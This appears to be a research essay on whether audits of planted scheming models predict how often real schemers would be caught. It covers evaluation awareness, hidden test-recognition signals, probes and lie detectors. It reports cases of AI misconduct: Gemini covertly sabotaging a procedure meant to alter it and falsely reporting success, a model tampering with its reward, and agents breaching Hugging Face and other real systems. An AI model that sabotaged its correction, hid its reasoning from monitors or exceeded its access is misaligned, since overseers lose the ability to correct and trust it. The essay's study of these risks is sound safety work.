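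Researchers can't reduce evaluation awareness to one number. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports at least three weakly linked traits, and only one of 15 correlations between different measures was statistically significant. A model that is good at recognising tests may not change its behaviour much when it recognises one.

### Looking for silent recognition

If auditors could tell from a model's activations that it had recognised a test, they could discount its good behaviour in that test. Donnelly and colleagues built a planted model to find out whether existing tools can detect this recognition.

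Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep using the symbol but stop mentioning evaluations in its written reasoning. The symbol gave the researchers a label for each answer, but a monitor reading the model's reasoning would usually see nothing suspicious.

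The symbol followed the model's beliefs to some extent. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers by default and in 94% when the researchers told the model that this was an evaluation. When they told it that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried. But by default, the model mainly recognised exam-style questions as evaluations. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice general-knowledge test, but in only 0.2% of answers in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. Telling the model that those scenarios were evaluations raised the rate only to 0.4%, so the symbol is of little use in the kind of test that an audit for scheming would rely on.

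The researchers then used three kinds of white-box tool to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. The best version of each kind had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, measured at the position in the text where the tools generally worked best. On one dataset, all three performed close to chance. The researchers consider this an easy setting because the model relied on obvious cues. Auditors therefore can't yet use these tools to rule out that a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

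### Making audits more realistic

Auditors can also try to make their tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's Petri tool normally generates the system prompts, software tools and code that the audited model sees, and a capable model may notice that they are artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri real prompts, tools and code to copy or adapt.

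They measured the effect with a "realism win rate". A judge, itself a language model, receives one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and decides which is more realistic. The judge repeats this with many real transcripts, and

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript / all pairs.

A judge that could not tell audits from real use would give a rate of about 50%. In five scenarios that tempted a coding model to alter an impossible test, the real materials raised the average rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge also described the audits as "too clean" less often.

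Some scenarios look artificial whatever materials they contain. When the auditor told a model that it would soon be shut down and gave it a chance to prevent this, the win rate stayed near 0% even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it to 19.3%. Real conversations about harmful subjects also tended to lose to other real conversations, so an audit on such a subject might score below 50% even if it imitated a real conversation perfectly.

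The experiment contained no known schemers, so the improvement from 4.6% to 32.8% does not show that audits would catch more of them. The only misconduct measured was how often the audited model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the coding task, and that did not change significantly. An older model cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

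A 32.8% win rate also doesn't mean that a model would recognise the other 67.2% of audits, because the judge compares two finished transcripts, while an audited model sees only its own conversation as it unfolds. The result may also depend on how sure a schemer wants to be before it acts. If it misbehaves only when it is 99% sure that a conversation is real, a large gain in realism may not change its behaviour. Kissane and colleagues suggest that such a threshold could exist. A direct test would use planted models that behave well whenever they recognise a test, and compare how often audits catch them with and without the real materials.

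OpenAI researchers tried another way to make tests realistic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Models showed about as much evaluation awareness in these replays as in real use, and far less than in traditional tests. The researchers also report that auditing the replays would have revealed a new kind of reward hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release.

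Realistic conversations, however, give a schemer few opportunities to act. The study aimed to detect new misbehaviour that occurs in at least about 0.003% of conversations, or one in 33,000. A schemer that waits for a rare chance to sabotage its developer could stay well below that rate. The replays also left out the company's internal use of its models, except in a separate experiment, and reproduced complicated tool use less faithfully than plain conversation. Auditors therefore face a trade-off, because scenarios that give a schemer a strong reason to act often look like tests.

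### What builders can imagine

Builders plant only goals they can think of, and auditors tend to look for ones they can think of. If both groups read the same research, they will think of many of the same goals. The auditors' search will then be better suited to planted cases than to natural ones, so r will be below 1.

Biologists face a related problem when they use animals to stand in for human patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that researchers often choose animals that show the right symptoms, even if the cause differs or is unknown. To study schizophrenia, for example, they may look at poor working memory in animals without reproducing the disorder. They can also leave out something important because nobody knows it matters. Similarly, a model trained to sabotage code reproduces a symptom of scheming, but it may have acquired that behaviour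 very differently from a model whose scheming arose naturally.

One reply is that auditors can catch a schemer without having imagined its goal. An auditor who reads a transcript in which a model disables a safety check can flag it without knowing why the model did it. An unforeseen goal may also produce strange, easily noticed behaviour. Builders' limited imagination is therefore a better reason to doubt any particular value of r than to conclude that r must be low. It hampers searches that work through a list of suspected goals more than it hampers searches for misconduct of any kind.

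### Reasons to expect easier catches

Builders often train planted models not to confess, but a model that acquired its goal by accident would not have had this training. An auditor might therefore expose it by asking about its goal, and r would then be above 1 for any search that relies on questioning the model.

Selection can have the same effect as training against confession. If developers retrain or discard every model that admits to a bad goal, only models that don't admit to one remain. A competent schemer would also have its own reason to keep quiet. Some models with hidden goals may be unable to confess because they can't describe what they are pursuing. Models that learned a behaviour from documents have read a description of it, but a natural schemer might never have read one.

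Early schemers may also be bad at hiding. A researcher who worked on the Claude Opus 4 assessment doubted that the model was faking good behaviour, because he thought it could not do so without revealing it in its written reasoning a noticeable fraction of the time. If scheming first appears in models that are barely capable of it, audits should catch those models more often than planted ones specially trained in concealment. This argument applies only while models remain bad at concealment, and the same researcher agreed that the assessment's methods would not be enough for more capable models. The rise in test recognition from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggests that at least one of the relevant abilities can improve quickly.

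Finally, accidental misalignment may show up in many settings, and audits are best at finding problems of that kind. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which narrow fine-tuning produced broad misbehaviour. Because that work deliberately trained models on narrow data, it shows that broad misbehaviour can arise as a side effect, but not that natural scheming would usually be broad. Scheming would also be less likely to succeed if the model misbehaved everywhere.

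All three arguments for easier catches apply to schemers that earlier tests would probably have exposed. They are strongest for an untested model and weaken with each round of testing it passes. r may therefore be above 1 for a search early in training and below 1 for the final audit of the same model. An organiser could not assume that a catch rate measured at one stage applied at the other.

### When a worst case gives a bound

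A model that is hard to catch with one method can be easy to catch with another. This is a problem for builders of worst-case models, who hope to avoid estimating r by making the planted model harder to catch than any real schemer.

Sleeper agents resisted safety training, but that does not make them hard to detect. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) notes that researchers have trained linear probes to detect backdoors, which are behaviours that a trigger activates. Such a probe may show that a model has a hidden aim without showing what the aim is, so it could succeed in an audit that only has to flag the model but fail in one that has to name the aim.

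Suppose a builder trains a planted model not to confess, and the training works so well that questioning catches the model 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a natural schemer. Suppose the same training also leaves strong traces in the planted model's activations.

| Search method | Catch rate on planted model | Catch rate on natural schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 10% | 30% |
| Reading activations | 90% | 20% |
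| Both, if independent | 91% | 44% |

The builder made the planted model harder to catch by questioning. But an audit that uses both methods catches the planted model about twice as often as it catches the natural schemer, so r for the whole audit is about 0.48. The planted model's 91% detection rate is therefore not a lower bound on the rate for natural schemers.

The catch rate for planted models is a true lower bound on the rate for natural schemers only if the planted models are at least as hard to catch with the exact combination of methods used in the audit. For a claim about the average catch rate, this only has to hold on average. For a claim that no schemer would escape, the planted models must be at least as hard to catch as the hardest natural schemer, and the audit must catch them every time. In both cases, the planted models must recognise tests and adapt to them at least as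 well as a natural schemer would, and the audit must not catch them through traces or damage that only planting leaves. Organisers also need enough independent planted cases to put a useful lower limit on the catch rate.

Organisers can support some of these conditions better than others. For example, they could give a planted model a full description of the audit, which a natural schemer would probably lack. Extra information should not make a competent schemer easier to catch, so if the audit still catches the planted model, that is good evidence that it would also catch schemers that know less but are otherwise similar. But a planted model that knew exactly which conversations were tests could behave perfectly in all of them, and an audit of its behaviour would catch nothing. The result would then show only that the detection rate for natural schemers is at least zero, which is already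 known.

Builders have no comparable way to make a planted goal harder to read from activations than any natural goal, because nobody knows what a natural goal would look like in activations. They can remove the traces they know about, but a tool might still pick up one they don't.

Organisers who can't show that r is at least 1 could give a weaker bound if they could defend a lower minimum for r. Catching all 29 planted models supports a detection rate of at least 90% on such models, so if r is at least 0.5, it supports a rate of at least 45% on natural schemers. But organisers would still need evidence that r is at least 0.5, and experiments with planted models alone can't supply it.

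## Tests on deception that nobody planted

Measuring r requires some deception that nobody planted. The direct test is to run one detector on planted and unplanted cases, with the same false alarm rate on both, and compare the catch rates. If it flags 80% of the planted lies and 60% of the unplanted ones, r is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, for that detector and those kinds of lie. The false alarm rates have to match because lowering the detector's threshold can raise its catch rate.

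Researchers have rarely been able to run this test, because it needs unplanted cases whose true status they know.

### Why labels are scarce

Researchers who plant a behaviour at least know what they trained, but with an ordinary model they have to infer from its behaviour whether it was deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues give examples of how that inference goes wrong. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility, and the President asks after an incident whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction. The benchmark would count this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

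A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. Anyone who assumed that Gemini still knew its real name would label its answers as lies, although Gemini may have believed them.

Researchers can sometimes tell that a model is being deceptive because it writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But if they label only those cases as deceptive, they can't tell whether a detector picks up deception or only written intentions to deceive. Cases from ordinary use are often even harder to label, because more explanations fit the same behaviour. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings.

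Even when the labels are correct, the problem from the software studies remains, because the known natural cases are the ones somebody has already caught. Suppose a company's models have told 100 unplanted lies, half of them easy to spot and half hard. Human reviewers find 40 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones. A detector that catches 90% of easy lies and 20% of hard ones would catch 37 of these 45, or 82%. If it also catches 80% of planted lies, r appears to be about 1. But the detector would catch only 55 of all 100 unplanted lies, so the true r is 0.69.

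### A probe that worked on sleeper agents

Most attempts at the direct test have used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe takes little compute to run and can work even when the model's answer looks innocent.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a very simple one for the sleeper agents, the models trained to misbehave after a cue. They gave a sleeper agent a short text in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. In one version the AI answers "yes", and in the other it answers "no". They recorded the activations at the end of each version and calculated

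direction = activations after "no" − activations after "yes".

They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction:

score = direction · activations at the end of the prompt,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The researchers never showed the probe the cue or any insecure code. Even so, it separated prompts that would make the model write insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The same method found nothing in the original model, which had no sleeper training.

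But the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best of them reached 95.3%. The model's activations differed so much when it was about to misbehave that even a direction chosen at random could detect the difference. Anthropic warned that this large difference might be an artefact of how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not show it.

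*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested that warning later the same year. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. The paper found that this training made answers more convincing but hardly more correct, even though nobody had asked the model to mislead people. On programming tasks, the share of wrong programs that human evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

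The researchers used a probe similar to Anthropic's, but with a small neural network in place of the single direction, and reported its best score across many settings. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people. A detector that performs at chance with a 1% false alarm rate catches about 1% of the deception, so r would be close to zero.

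The result shows that this probe could not find convincing errors, but it is much weaker evidence about lies. The researchers labelled answers as right or wrong, which they could check, and not as honest or dishonest. A model can write a persuasive but wrong program that it believes is correct, and a good lie detector should not flag that program. Some of the misleading answers contained invented statistics, which hints at deception, but the experiment does not establish how many of the wrong answers the model knew to be wrong.

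### Lies with checked beliefs

Later researchers narrowed the target to statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. They no longer have to prove that the model intended to deceive, but they still have to show what it believes. A detector of such statements will miss a model that misleads with true statements or sincerely believes in a harmful aim.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of planted models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. So they trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the belief that their answers deny. One silently assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that it should use feminine endings and does so. If the user asks directly, it reasons that it knows the user's sex and should deny it, then does.

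They tested four detectors and measured

balanced accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2,

which is 0.5 for guessing. Three of the detectors read activations or the probabilities of the model's words. When ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, the median scores of these three were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained liars, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Researchers had induced the lies in both groups, so the drop says nothing directly about natural deception, but it shows how little a good score on one kind of lie promises for another.

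The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to their own selection, since they kept only models whose reasoning showed they were lying. They call the problem circular because researchers must detect a lie by some other means before they can prove it. Every proven lie, trained or natural, is therefore one that at least one method can catch.

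### Telling FIBS

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares planted and unplanted lies. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model knowingly says something false. In nearly all of them, the conversation or common knowledge shows that the statement is false. They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. For most of these tests, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

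The unplanted lies came from five sizes of Qwen3.5 and from Kimi K3, all as their Chinese developers released them. The researchers asked them 90 politically sensitive questions on which such models are known to make false statements. The planted lies came from eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. The eighth steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs.

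The table gives results for the most flexible of the four probe designs, a small neural network that reads several layers and many positions in the text.

| | Political questions | Planted goals |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | A judge model from another company | The known goal, a judge, and the model's written reasoning |
| AUROC | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model | 0.63 to 0.997, median 0.91 |
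| False alarm rate the threshold aimed at | 5% | 2% |
| Lies caught | At least 86%, except on the smallest model | 5% to 94%, median 40% |

Taken at face value, the results show that the probe caught unplanted lies more than twice as often as planted ones. That would make r greater than 2, compared with near zero for the probe in the earlier experiment.

The figures are not comparable enough for that. The threshold was looser for the political questions, although for the models in the table's last row, at most 4% of honest answers to those questions were false alarms. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers above 90 or below 10. This discarded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers, including the evasive and half-true ones that would probably be hardest to classify. Each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, so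 the probe may partly have learned which questions get honest answers. The researchers had also filtered the planted lies, keeping those that the model's own reasoning exposed, but such lies are not necessarily easy to detect in the activations that the probe read.

The judge could tell whether an answer was false but not whether the model knew it was false. The same models sometimes answered truthfully, which suggests that they had the information. It is less clear why they gave false answers. Their developers may have deliberately trained them to, in which case the developers did plant the behaviour, though not as a test for probes. The answers come from real products and may be lies, but they are poor substitutes for examples of scheming, because a model that repeats a government's position would not be hiding a goal from its developer.

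The two groups also lie about different things. The political questions concern events in the world, while the planted models have to lie about themselves, and a model may not know what it has been trained to do. The probe did worst on a model trained to fail mathematics questions asked in English, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers had the model answer such a question before asking about its goal. The model may not have "believed" it had the goal until it had seen an example. Some of the low catch rates on planted models may therefore be due more to incomplete planting than to skilful lying.

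With a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the Bird Labs model's denials when the prompt said that the user was a business customer, but only 2% of the same kind of denial when it said that the user was on the free plan. The model doesn't promote Bird Labs to free users, so the researchers suggest that the character it plays for free users believes it has no goal of promoting Bird Labs. A model whose scheming arose naturally might pass an audit in the same way if its goal were dormant at the time.

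A third experiment in the study comes closer to measuring belief in ordinary models. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept those that a model answered the same way every time. They then gave the model a hint pointing to a different answer. A model that switched was presumably stating something it did not believe. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the same probe flagged between 53% and 97% of these answers on all but the smallest models of two families. The lies are unplanted in the sense that nobody trained the models to tell them, but the researchers' hints prompted them.

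Planted models may also fail to show which detection method is better. As a baseline, the researchers used the probability that the model gave to admitting it had lied. This baseline did as well as the probe on the planted models, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both, but the probe beat it on the political questions for the larger Qwen models. Someone who had tested only planted models might have decided that the probe was not worth building.

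The 2024 result had put in doubt whether a probe trained mostly on artificial lies could catch lies that nobody planted for a test. Hollinsworth and colleagues show that it can catch some, but they do not give a value of r that anyone could use to correct a catch rate for schemers.

### What audits find in ordinary models

Auditors can also look for unplanted misconduct by putting released models into invented situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent at Google DeepMind. The team plans to remove the parts of a model connected with introspection. Gemini has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly arranged for the procedure to change nothing, then reported that the job had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project lead asked precise questions.

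The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and another language model classified the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 runs and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did. With only 20 runs per model, the true rate of covert interference in any one of those ten could still be as high as about 14%.

The clearest of these transcripts can be labelled as deceptive with unusual confidence, because Gemini's report contradicted its actions and it had written beforehand that it needed to intervene subtly. But in 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. Smith and colleagues' worry about role play therefore still applies, since a model that suspects the situation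 is fictional may be acting out the story it was given.

Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and refined this scenario partly by trying it on Gemini, so the 11 in 20 does not estimate how often Gemini sabotages real work. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would lead it to sabotage. The transcripts would be more useful for testing directly whether monitors catch planted and unplanted sabotage at the same rate. A developer could run its monitors on these transcripts and on planted sabotage of the same sort, as long as the monitors had played no part in finding the transcripts.

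### Misalignment that grows out of reward hacking

Some cases of reward hacking in training fall between planted and natural deception. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 80 of the company's real training environments. Models had cheated in some of these during actual training runs, and reviewers had found that the others allowed cheating. The company normally tries to repair or remove such environments, but for this experiment it deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on them.

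Training gave the model a strong tendency to seek high scores. In simulations where another language model simulated every outside system, it tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training and more than several of Anthropic's released models.

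The researchers chose bad training environments, and the wider misconduct grew out of them, though nobody trained the model to attack anything. Auditing such models would test whether a search can find misconduct whose form the models' builders had not specified, which is a good reason to make more of them. But the researchers knew what they had done to the model and had a fair idea of what to look for. The behaviour they describe is also reward seeking, which need not involve scheming.

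Anthropic has described similar problems in its ordinary training and, roughly, how it found them. It detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat only late in training. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and they discarded three days of training. During a freeze that began in April, the company flagged over 10% of its training environments for various faults.

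In some cases, automated monitors flagged a faulty environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm. A test of the monitors alone would have counted these cases as detections.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models caused harm outside the laboratory during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so the incidents show how well developers' ordinary safeguards dealt with unauthorised actions that arose naturally.

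OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models escaped from an internal evaluation and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

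OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to itself. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk by the company to describe how it found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The company also says its public products' guardrails would have detected the incident. If so, the weakness lay more in where OpenAI used the detector than in the detector itself. A catch rate measured on public products would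 not have applied to a research system that lacked the same guardrails.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, so the earliest breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

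Anthropic attributes the breaches partly to the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Its tests had already found both tendencies, which it described in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, but its monitoring missed the breaches themselves. A developer needs separate catch rates for tendencies and acts, because it can know that a model is reckless without knowing when the model has broken into a system.

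In another case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests.

None of these incidents is an established case of scheming. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". The models used unauthorised channels to communicate, but that alone doesn't show that they were hiding a lasting goal from their developer. In Anthropic's incidents, the company had told the models that they had no internet access, and in one case a fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic has not yet determined how far the models realised that the systems were real. It is rerunning the incidents with small changes to the environment and examining the models' activations, much as Smith and colleagues recommend for telling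 deception from error.

The incidents don't give a catch rate either, because nobody knows how many similar acts went unnoticed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis can't show how many such acts occurred in the preceding two months.

Developers could still run a new monitor on the records of all five incidents. If it flagged all five and the incidents were independent, the 95% lower bound on its catch rate would be about 55%. But the three Anthropic breaches probably share causes, and the bound would apply only to incidents as noticeable as these.
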